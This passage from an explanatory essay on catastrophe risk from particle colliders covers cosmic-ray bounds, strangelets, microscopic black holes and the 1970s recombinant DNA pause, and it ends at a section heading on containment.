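where E is the energy of the ray and m is the energy contained in the mass of a proton at rest, about 0.94 GeV. A ray therefore needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts (eV) to match the LHC. The most energetic rays that physicists have observed carry about 10²⁰ eV.

About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ rays of at least 10¹⁷ eV hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so the whole planet receives

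5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ = 250,000 rays per second

The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Multiplying this by the number of hits per second gives about 3.5 × 10²² hits, which Ellis and colleagues state as "over 3 × 10²²".

The LHC was expected to produce a billion collisions a second in each of its two largest detectors for about ten million seconds a year, or 10¹⁶ a year. Over the planned life of the experiments, that is about 10¹⁷ collisions per detector and 2 × 10¹⁷ for the pair. Dividing the number of cosmic-ray hits on the Earth by this total gives about 150,000, so the Earth has been through the equivalent of roughly 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

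By the rule of three, 100,000 programmes without a disaster give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 per programme. That is a weak bound for the destruction of the Earth, but counting larger bodies makes it much stronger. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays have repeated the LHC programme there about a billion times, and the bound falls to 3 in a billion. The visible universe contains about 10¹¹ galaxies with about 10¹¹ stars each. Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic rays have repeated the programme about 10³¹ times on all these stars, and repeat it another 3 × 10¹³ times every second.

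These larger counts help only if a collision on a star would have the same consequences as one at the LHC, and there is a reason to doubt this for some of the suggested disasters.

### Fast debris and slow debris

In a collider, particles can meet head-on at the same speed, so a heavy new particle could be left almost at rest and might stay inside the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a particle in the Earth that is nearly stationary, so the same new particle would usually be carried forward at close to the speed of light. It might then fly straight through the Earth or break up on the way, in which case the Earth's survival would be no evidence about the slow particle.

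Cosmic rays striking the Earth produce fast-moving particles, while colliders can also produce slow ones. How much this difference matters depends on the disaster. A vacuum bubble would expand whatever its starting speed. Magnetic monopoles are hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, and in some theories they could make protons decay. Their magnetic charge would be so strong that the Earth would stop even the fast ones, so any that cosmic rays produced would still be here. A fast, stable black hole with no electric charge might pass through the Earth, so physicists had to look at denser stars. For strangelets, the difference in speed was the weakest point in the argument.

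### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A heavier kind, the strange quark, normally decays in a tiny fraction of a second. But in 1984, the physicist Edward Witten suggested that a large lump of all three kinds, known as strange matter, might have less energy per quark than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei could still exist if this were true, because a nucleus would have to convert many of its quarks into strange quarks at once to become strange matter, and converting only one or two raises its energy. A small lump that already contained enough strange quarks could avoid this barrier.

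Kent lists five conditions that would all have to hold for RHIC to cause a disaster:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with a negative electric charge can be stable.
3. Collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to matter.
4. Such a strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with nuclei and grows, and keeps growing until it has consumed the Earth.

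A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them and sit in the wall of the machine like an unusual atom. Busza and colleagues calculated that, at room temperature, a strangelet with a charge of six would fuse with hydrogen at a rate of about one in 10 to the power of 200,000 per second. A negative strangelet would attract the nearest nucleus and absorb part of it. Absorbing protons would make it positive, but it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. Busza and colleagues knew of nothing that would stop this growth.

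They thought each of the first three conditions was unlikely to hold. Nobody has found strange matter. In a small lump, a large share of the quarks lie near the surface, where they are less tightly bound, so small strangelets should be unstable even if large ones are stable. Strange quarks are heavier than the others, so a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. The debris of a heavy-ion collision is so hot that a strangelet would fall apart. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of making one to the chance of producing an ice cube in a furnace.

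If a disaster would require several independent arguments like these to all be wrong, the danger is very small, but nobody could say how small. Busza and colleagues admitted that physicists could not yet reliably calculate the properties of strange matter, even though the underlying theory was well established. They turned to the Moon for evidence that relied less on theory.

### Bounds from the Moon

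The Moon is a better target than the Earth because it has no atmosphere, so heavy nuclei from space hit its iron-rich surface directly. Even using the lowest iron content measured at six Apollo landing sites, Busza and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place there in five billion years, at energies of at least 10 GeV per proton or neutron. This is the energy range of the AGS, an older and less powerful accelerator at Brookhaven.

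Most strangelets from these collisions would be moving too fast to survive. The formula that Busza and colleagues used gives a typical dangerous strangelet a 17% chance of stopping intact in lunar soil if it starts at a tenth of the speed of light, and a chance of about one in 20 million at three tenths. The bound therefore depends on how many strangelets would start out slow. Busza and colleagues assumed that strangelets would often move along with one of the two original nuclei. On the Moon, one of those nuclei is at rest, so some strangelets would be slow. The researchers tried four versions of this assumption and used the least favourable for their bounds. They rounded its result to a millionth as many surviving strangelets per collision on the Moon as at RHIC.

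The Moon has had about 2 × 10²² iron collisions at RHIC's energy, and a millionth of that is 2 × 10¹⁶. If the chance of a surviving strangelet per RHIC collision were more than 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶, the Moon should by now have produced at least one and turned into strange matter. Multiplying that limit by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

Three different choices of comparison gave three bounds. They appeared in October 1999 and changed in a revised version the following year.

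| Collisions on the Moon treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Bound for RHIC's ten years, first version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the lower AGS energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at the AGS energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The revised bounds are ten times lower because they account for the fact that a strangelet would also have to survive being slowed down at RHIC, which the first version had ignored. Busza and colleagues took the lowest bound most seriously, because theory suggested that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold. The Moon provides no bound for the comparison closest to RHIC, nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy, because there have been too few such collisions.

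In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues described the two weaker bounds, one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent criticised it, and wrote that they were not trying to decide what upper limit would be acceptable.

Kent later guessed that the mistake came from treating strong evidence against a near-certain disaster as strong evidence of safety. On the weaker assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving that is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, so its survival rules out a near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be only one. The chance of there being none would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so the Moon's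 survival is weak evidence against a disaster that unlikely.

Each bound in the table is the risk at which the Moon would have had this 37% chance of survival. A 95% bound would be about three times higher, for the same reason that the rule of three uses 3/n and not 1/n. One in 100,000 would become about one in 33,000.

### A bound from exploding stars

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the theorists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz looked for evidence that would hold up even if every strangelet were produced at rest relative to the collision's center of mass. None of the strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would then survive, because they would all be moving through it at more than 99.99% of the speed of light, while all of those made at RHIC would survive.

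To judge the risk, physicists considered collisions between two cosmic rays in interstellar space. Sometimes two heavy nuclei with similar energies meet head-on, as they do in RHIC, and leave their debris almost at rest. A strangelet from such a collision would drift until a cloud of gas collapsed into a new star and took the strangelet with it. The strangelet would then convert the star, which would explode like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in each galaxy, which limits how often this could happen.

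Dar and colleagues counted only cosmic-ray collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold, at RHIC's energy. Let p be the chance that one such collision produces a dangerous strangelet. Over the age of the galaxy, these collisions would have produced about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre. A typical star forms from the gas in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so the average number of strangelets per star is 10¹⁶ × p. If p were 10⁻¹⁹, one star in a thousand would contain a strangelet, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. With p below 10⁻¹⁹, the chance that RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would produce a dangerous strangelet is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

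A strangelet that consumed a planet or star very slowly might cause no visible explosion, although the star would be brighter than it should be. The bound for this slower disaster was one in 500,000.

Dar and colleagues also claimed their result showed that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this does not follow. Their bound on the risk was one in 50 million per decade, and there are 50 million decades in 500 million years, so RHIC could be almost certain to destroy the Earth at some point in that time and still satisfy the bound.

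### Ways in which the bounds could fail

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate. He accepted that the theoretical arguments against strangelets might be sound, and asked only whether the bounds would hold if those arguments failed. He argued that a bound can be no more reliable than the assumptions behind it, so anyone who claims a bound of one in 50 million has to be at least that confident in every one of those assumptions. Nobody had tried to justify that confidence.

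The bounds from the Moon assume that iron behaves like gold. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei produce dangerous strangelets, none of the three bounds holds, whatever the speed of the strangelets. Kent also questioned the formulas for how fast strangelets would move and how easily they would break up.

The supernova argument avoids these problems but has its own:

- A strangelet might decay after a millionth of a second, or after a million years. At RHIC, it would have reached ordinary matter long before then. In space, it would disappear before a star could form around it.
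- Strangelets in space would mostly meet hydrogen. If hydrogen turned them into something harmless and heavier nuclei made them grow, those in space would never reach a star in a dangerous form.
- Each time a strangelet absorbed a nucleus and threw off fragments, it would recoil. Enough random kicks might speed it up until it broke apart in a later collision.
- Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets slower than a tenth of the speed of light would survive collisions with hydrogen. They based this on how ordinary nuclei behave, and a different threshold would change the bound considerably.

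In their revised version, Busza and colleagues acknowledged the problem of short-lived strangelets but noted that it does not affect the bounds from the Moon, where a strangelet would meet dense matter at once. Someone could still defeat every bound by combining assumptions, and the four physicists conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They considered the necessary combination bizarre and stood by the theoretical case.

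Worst-case assumptions had worked better for atmospheric ignition, where the reaction still died out. When Busza and colleagues made such assumptions about strangelets, their bound of one in 50 billion disappeared, leaving no bound at all. They had to argue that some of the worst cases were too implausible to count, which meant relying on the kind of theoretical judgement that the evidence from the Moon was supposed to make unnecessary.

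Kent also raised a danger from positively charged strangelets that almost everyone had dismissed. A positive strangelet in a laboratory wall would be harmless, but one inside the Sun might not be, because the pressure there would overcome the electrical repulsion between it and atomic nuclei. People send spacecraft towards the Sun, and engineers might conceivably build one with parts from an old particle detector. Kent thought the risk was fairly small but that any contaminated material would need careful handling.

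### What RHIC's own data added

RHIC started up in 2000, and its results supported some of the disputed assumptions. Ellis and colleagues reported that it had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. A single model, in which the particles come from a source at about 1.6 trillion degrees, described both the copper and the gold results. The particles' speeds varied at least as widely as Busza and colleagues had assumed for strangelets. Searches for strangelets at RHIC and in cosmic rays found none.

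These results make iron a better substitute for gold than it was in 1999. They are less conclusive about the speed of strangelets, since RHIC measured only known kinds of particles. They also came from the machine whose safety was in question. Kent had argued that a cautious series of early experiments could have tested the physics before Brookhaven ran the full programme.

Based on the same data, Ellis and colleagues expected strangelets to be even less likely at the LHC than at RHIC. Strangelets need a surplus of quarks over antiquarks, and this surplus becomes more thinly spread as collision energy rises. They added that the first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial test of the furnace model.

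### Whether survival counts as evidence

A more basic objection to the cosmic-ray argument is that the rule of three is useful only if we could have found a record that contained a disaster. If a disaster would have killed everyone who might look at the record, anyone who looks is certain to find no disaster in it, however likely disasters are. This bias is called an **observer selection effect**.

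Tegmark and Bostrom argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that Earth's long survival gives people a false sense of security. In their example, vacuum decay destroys a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years. Almost all regions would be gone, but the inhabitants of a lucky one would look back on a long and peaceful history, just as we do.

This bias doesn't weaken all the evidence equally. The Earth and the Sun have to survive for us to exist, so the counts of 100,000 LHC programmes for the Earth and a billion for the Sun are open to the objection. The Moon's survival may be too, because Dar and colleagues expected a runaway conversion to end in something like a supernova, and nobody on Earth would have survived that happening to the Moon. The bound from supernovae is free of the bias, since we would still be here to see a star explode in another galaxy. Vacuum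 decay is the hardest case, because we could never see a bubble that had destroyed some other place. Any sign of it would reach us at the same moment as the bubble itself.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would work even for vacuum decay, and used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most planets with observers would have formed early, before catastrophes had destroyed many places. The Earth formed fairly late. They assumed that catastrophes strike at random, on average once every τ years, so that a place has a probability of e^(−t/τ) of lasting for t years. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by this probability, then calculated how likely an observer would be to live on a planet that formed as late as ours. This ruled out values of τ below 2.5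 billion years with 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years.

They then applied this to accelerators. Based on the Brookhaven review, they assumed that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing one per billion years by 1,000 gave them an upper bound of 10⁻¹² per year for the risk from accelerators.

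Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a mistake in this inference. Suppose one planet forms five billion years after the Big Bang and another nine billion years after it, and each needs 4.6 billion years to produce observers. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, both planets have the same chance of lasting that long. Frequent catastrophes therefore reduce the numbers of early and late planets with observers in the same proportion, so the date of the Earth's formation is no evidence about how frequent catastrophes are.

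Tegmark and Bostrom's formula gives a different answer because it also counts catastrophes from before a planet existed. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed, and a strangelet that arrived before the solar system formed would be unlikely to have stayed nearby. Vacuum decay is an exception because a bubble that swept through our region before the Sun formed would have left nothing to make a planet from. Kent's objection therefore refutes the general bound, but it is much weaker against applying the argument to vacuum decay. Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000, saying it would be only ten on the Brookhaven review's more conservative assumptions.

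Our survival may be better evidence that vacuum decay is rare than Tegmark and Bostrom allowed. Philosophers often discuss a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, our existence is much more likely if vacuum decay is rare than if it is common, and counting it as evidence gives roughly the original bound. The opposing view is that in a large enough universe, somebody would survive somewhere even if vacuum decay were common, and that person would see exactly what we see. Whether this cancels the evidence depends on how to reason about being one observer among many, and philosophers haven't agreed on that.

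Physics provides some evidence on vacuum decay that does not depend on our having survived. Measurements of the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, suggest that our vacuum may not be the lowest-energy state. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that dislodging it would take about a thousand Higgs bosons in the same place. The chance of a collision producing that many together is exponentially small, comparable to the chance of the vacuum decaying on its own. He also argued that vastly more high-energy collisions have probably occurred where cosmic rays originate than physicists usually count in open space. If so, the universe has seen many more such collisions than Hut and Rees allowed for.

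### Colliders of 100 TeV

Physicists have proposed proton colliders of around 100 TeV, seven times the LHC's design energy. The cosmic-ray argument still applies to them, but with much less margin on Earth. By the formula above, a cosmic ray needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV to match such a collider. The most energetic rays observed, at 10²⁰ eV, exceed this and produce collisions of about 430 TeV when they hit a stationary proton.

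These rays are much rarer, however, and only about one per year lands on each square kilometre of the Earth. Over 4.5 billion years, that comes to roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ hits, ten times the number of collisions planned for the LHC's two largest detectors. If the new collider made ten times as many collisions as the LHC, the Earth's history would amount to about one trial of the collider's full programme, and one uneventful trial gives almost no bound on the risk. The Sun's survival would count as about 10,000 trials and give a bound of 3 in 10,000. For a strong bound, physicists would have to count all the stars in the visible universe, which together have been through about 10²⁶ such trials.

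Vacuum decay is less of a problem, because the collisions that Hut and Rees counted were a million times more energetic than 100 TeV. Strangelets should be even less likely than at the LHC if the trend that Ellis and colleagues described continues. New particles that are stable and have no electric charge are a harder case. At 100 TeV, those that cosmic rays produce would move even faster, and ordinary stars might fail to stop them.

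## Several layers of argument about black holes at the LHC

A stable black hole with no electric charge is a hard case for the cosmic-ray argument, because a fast one could pass straight through the Earth. In Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes, because the gravity between particles is far too weak. But in the late 1990s, physicists proposed theories in which space has undetected extra dimensions, and gravity looks weak because it spreads into them. At short enough distances, gravity would act at its full strength. If this happened at energies of around 1 TeV, collisions at the LHC could produce microscopic black holes. In 2001, Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg predicted that the rate would then be about one a second.

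Physicists mostly found this exciting, because they expected the black holes to vanish at once. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes radiate energy and shrink, and that small ones do so fastest. But Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly.

In *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano worked out what would happen if Hawking was wrong that black holes evaporate. Giddings was a theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Mangano worked at CERN and, with four colleagues, wrote its safety review, which relies on the paper's calculations. Giddings and Mangano's argument has layers, each of which assumes that the one before it has failed.

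### Why a microscopic black hole should decay

Hawking's original derivation of black hole radiation uses waves of such high frequency that nobody knows whether ordinary physics applies to them. Other physicists have since reached the same result in ways that avoid this problem. William Unruh, who worked on a similar effect in sound waves, called the derivation "shaky" but the effect "almost certainly right".

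Giddings and Mangano also gave a reason to expect black holes to decay that does not depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has no conserved property that ordinary matter lacks, so it should be able to turn back into ordinary matter. The natural timescale for this is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, too short for light to cross a thousandth of a proton's width.

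### Black holes that keep their electric charge

Suppose that both arguments are wrong and the black holes are stable. Quarks are charged, so most black holes made from them would be charged at first. Physicists know how matter slows a fast charged particle, and the process doesn't depend on what is inside the particle. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. If the LHC could make such black holes, cosmic rays would already have left billions of them inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.

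A black hole might lose its charge, however. The intense electric field around it should create pairs of charged particles out of empty space, and the black hole would absorb the ones with the opposite charge until it was neutral. This process, called the Schwinger mechanism, relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so a theory that removes one would probably remove the other. Giddings and Mangano still assumed that black holes become neutral but do not decay, although nobody had a consistent theory in which this happens.

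### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. It would typically have to cross about 3 million kilometres of rock, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter, to slow down. Black holes made by cosmic rays would therefore pass through the Earth and the Sun. Most of those made at the LHC would also escape into space, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival is no evidence about these slow black holes, so Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast they would grow.

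A black hole moving through matter gains mass at the rate

π × r² × ρ × v

where ρ is the density of the matter and v is the speed of the black hole through it. The capture radius, r, is the distance within which the black hole's gravity can tear an atomic nucleus away from its neighbours. It is much larger than the black hole itself and increases as the black hole gains mass. Once r is wider than an atom, about one angstrom (10⁻¹⁰ metres), matter flows in like a fluid, and the speed of sound in the matter takes the place of v.

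The growth time depends mainly on the **crossover radius**, the distance beyond which gravity follows the familiar weak law. As long as the capture radius is smaller than this, the strong short-range gravity feeds the black hole. Beyond it, only ordinary gravity helps, and the black hole is still tiny. In this last stage, each doubling of the capture radius takes half as long as the one before, so most of the time goes on the first few doublings. With the values Giddings and Mangano used for the Earth, the last stage takes roughly

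600 billion years ÷ (crossover radius in angstroms)

For a crossover radius of 200 angstroms, this stage takes 3 billion years. The stage just before it takes about as long, for a total of around 6 billion years. The solar system has about 5 billion years left, so a black hole with a crossover radius below 200 angstroms would not have time to do any harm.

With a larger crossover radius, the margin disappears, and in the worst cases the calculated time falls to tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Giddings and Mangano admitted that these times were "too short to provide comfortable constraints" and looked for evidence in denser bodies.

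### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, with about as much mass as the Sun in a volume the size of the Earth. Its matter is dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole, which would then grow about 19,000 times faster than in the Earth. If the crossover radius were 15 angstroms, the black hole would consume the star in about 5 million years, and a larger radius would shorten that time.

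Giddings and Mangano looked for heavy white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field would make cosmic rays radiate away much of their energy before they hit the surface. They listed eight, four of which are at least about a billion years old. They also allowed for cosmic rays at these energies being mostly iron nuclei. An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so fewer collisions would be violent enough to make a black hole. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron, more than 5,000 black holes would have stopped in such a star within 10 million years.

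Like the evidence from supernovae, the evidence from white dwarfs is free of the observer selection effect.

The table below gives the results for theories with different numbers of dimensions, counting time as a dimension. The first row is for the largest crossover radius that experiments allowed.

| Dimensions | Shortest time for a black hole to consume the Earth | Longest time for black holes to consume a dense star |
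|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hundreds of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | Over 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

White dwarfs can't stop the heaviest black holes if there are eight or more dimensions, although the black holes would then grow extremely slowly inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano looked for additional evidence in neutron stars, which are denser. Neutron stars have such strong magnetic fields that few cosmic rays reach them with enough energy. But some orbit close to an ordinary star, and cosmic rays hitting that companion would make neutral black holes, which could cross to the neutron star unaffected by its field. This argument is weaker than the one from white dwarfs because it requires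 a reasonable share of the cosmic rays to be protons. A second argument relied on neutrinos at high energies, where experiments had not yet detected them.

### Why there is no gap

Black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth if the crossover radius were below 200 angstroms, and they would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see if it were above 15 angstroms. These ranges overlap, so at least one argument holds whatever the true value is. Even if the 200-angstrom limit were ten times too high, the ranges would still overlap.

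Giddings and Mangano made worst-case assumptions in both calculations, which meant assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in dense stars. Faster growth would make a black hole more dangerous to the Earth, but it would also strengthen the evidence from the stars, because the black hole would have destroyed them sooner. For example, physicists don't know exactly how a black hole grows when its capture radius is between the size of the extra dimensions and the crossover radius. Giddings and Mangano set the capture radius to the larger value for the Earth and the smaller one for white dwarfs throughout this stage. They also treated the Earth's solid rock as a fluid that falls freely into the black hole. If they had used a single best guess for both calculations, an error could have opened a gap between the two ranges without anyone noticing.

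### A conclusion without a probability

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but gave neither a probability estimate nor a numerical upper bound. Instead, they described in words how unlikely each premise was. They called it "somewhat unlikely" that gravity becomes strong at energies the LHC can reach, and "exceedingly improbable, if not impossible" that Hawking radiation and the more general arguments for decay both fail. They found it "very difficult to conceive" of a consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not decay.

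These phrases are probability estimates without numbers. The claim about white dwarfs is different, because observation rules out the disaster if its premises are true. Neither can be compared directly with a limit on acceptable risk such as one in a million. Giddings and Mangano also did not estimate the chance of a mistake in their own reasoning, a question that Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined.

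Ellis and colleagues went further and wrote that stable black holes would present "no conceivable danger". This overstates the case, since Giddings and Mangano had described the danger in detail before using the ages of stars to rule it out.

### Plaga's radiating black holes

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), Rainer Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, described a black hole that would be dangerous to the Earth but leave white dwarfs intact. He started from a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes radiate much more slowly than usual, but the radiation becomes stronger as they gain mass.

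In Plaga's example, the extra dimension has a scale of 1,000 angstroms, in the range where the argument for the Earth's safety depends on evidence from white dwarfs. A trapped black hole would reach about a kilogram in less than three milliseconds. Its radiation would then push matter away as fast as gravity pulled it in, so its mass would stay constant. It would give off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth. Near the surface, this would be like a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second. Inside a white dwarf, the same process would give off about a ten-thousandth of the power the star already loses as it cools, so astronomers wouldn't notice it and the star would survive.

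Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). They calculated that a black hole of that size would radiate about 0.1 microwatts, 10²³ times less than Plaga's figure. The power depends on the radius, and they said Plaga had used a relation between mass and radius that holds only for ordinary four-dimensional black holes. By that relation, his black hole would be at least 10¹⁵ times smaller than he had assumed.

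Plaga answered that he had deliberately used the Casadio–Harms formula and that his critics were assuming the standard theory. This explains where his number came from, but not why a model that was supposed to make black holes radiate less than usual made them radiate vastly more at this size.

Casadio and Harms, who created the model, then worked with Sergio Fabi to calculate how the mass and speed of such black holes would change over time. In *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009), they found that some would never grow, while the others would grow briefly and then evaporate before becoming large enough to swallow whole atoms.

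Plaga objected that this result depended on a free parameter, the critical mass, being below about 10,000 kilograms. He calculated that it could be larger if the extra dimension had a scale of more than about 15 micrometres, and experiments at the time allowed scales of up to 44 micrometres. His objection has some merit, because Casadio and colleagues had based their limit on an example in which the scale was 1 micrometre. But it shows only that the model allows runaway growth for some parameter values, and Plaga would still need his disputed radiation to explain why white dwarfs survive.

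Plaga also raised a problem that doesn't depend on this model. Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes at least three times heavier than the mass at which quantum effects on gravity become strong, because no theory reliably describes lighter ones. Plaga suggested that these lighter black holes might interact more weakly than expected and pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano did not address this in their reply, but their original paper contains a partial answer. The gravity a black hole needs to swallow the Earth would also slow it down in a star. The answer is only partial because a black hole made at the LHC could start out slow and would not need to be stopped.

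### Rössler's objection to Hawking radiation

Otto Rössler, a German chemist known for his work on chaos theory, argued in 2008 that Hawking radiation does not exist. He based this on his own reinterpretation of Einstein's equations for the space around a black hole. Two specialists in general relativity, Domenico Giulini and Hermann Nicolai, replied that he had misunderstood the theory. Giddings and Mangano assumed no Hawking radiation when they calculated how fast black holes would grow, so their calculation would stand even if he were right on that point. To show that the LHC was dangerous, he would also have had to explain why old white dwarfs still exist.

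### Searches at the LHC

A black hole that decayed by Hawking radiation would produce a burst of many energetic particles. The teams running ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's two largest detectors, have looked for such bursts since the first high-energy collisions in 2010 and have found no black holes. In 2018, the CMS team reported on collisions at 13 TeV and ruled out black holes with masses of up to about 10 TeV in some theories with extra dimensions.

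These results make it less likely that the LHC can produce black holes at all. If it can't, the other layers of argument are unnecessary. But the results are weaker evidence about stable black holes, the kind people feared. A stable, neutral black hole would leave the detector without producing a burst, and physicists could infer its presence only from an imbalance in the momentum of the other particles. The 10 TeV limit assumes that black holes decay immediately, so it doesn't apply to stable ones.

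Plaga had suggested that physicists raise the collision energy by a factor of about two at a time and check the data for signs of danger before going higher. He also objected to running the machine under CERN's plan to record and analyse only one in ten million collisions. If a detector picked up a possible long-lived black hole, he suggested stopping the machine to study the event. He pointed out that biologists had taken similar precautions with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The LHC did start at 7 TeV and reach 13 TeV only in 2015, but this was because of technical problems.

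## Containment in place of a probability at Asilomar

The biologists whose precautions Plaga admired had less basis for calculating a probability than the physicists did. They had no count of natural trials comparable to the cosmic-ray collisions, and no theory that could predict how a new organism would behave. In 1975 they agreed on rules for going ahead without a probability.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, so that a piece from one species will stick to a piece from another. To copy a foreign piece, they attach it to a vector, often a plasmid, which is a small ring of DNA that bacteria replicate along with their own. They then put the vector into a host bacterium, and the foreign DNA multiplies as the bacteria divide.

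The usual host was *Escherichia coli*. Strains of this species live in the human gut, where they can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying tumour virus genes or a toxin gene might get into someone's gut and spread from person to person, or pass the genes to other bacteria that would spread.

### Berg's planned experiment

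In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the experiment that June and worried that it might cause cancer in people. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) includes part of a letter to *Science* and *Nature* that Pollack and his colleague Joseph Sambrook drafted at the time. They called the dangers of such work "immense" and argued that scientists should ask whether a dangerous experiment needed to be done at all. They never sent the letter, because they feared that Cold Spring Harbor's director, James Watson, would retaliate.

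Berg heard the same worry in Sicily that summer, when he lectured on his hybrid DNA at a school for molecular biologists. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, he remembered about eighty people drinking beer until midnight and arguing about the hazards. He later made the hybrid molecule but gave up his plan to put it into bacteria.

Some of his colleagues thought caution had drawbacks too. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier Asilomar meeting on the hazards of virus research that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. He thought researchers should accept some risk, even if five or ten people died. Black was proposing an acceptable limit, stated in deaths, but the 1975 meeting did not produce one.

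### The letter of July 1974

By 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had shown that plasmids could carry foreign genes into *E. coli*, which made the work much easier to copy. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy formed a committee led by Berg. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of the researchers then requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus transfer that Berg had abandoned.

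The committee published its answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

1. making new plasmids that would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance;
2. joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

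They also urged care with ordinary animal DNA, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and Watson, whom Pollack and Sambrook had been afraid to offend.

The signatories said their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They gave no probability, and they acknowledged that the pause might sacrifice some worthwhile science. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the pause. It was to last until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading, and the second turned out to be easier.

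### Matching containment to judged risk

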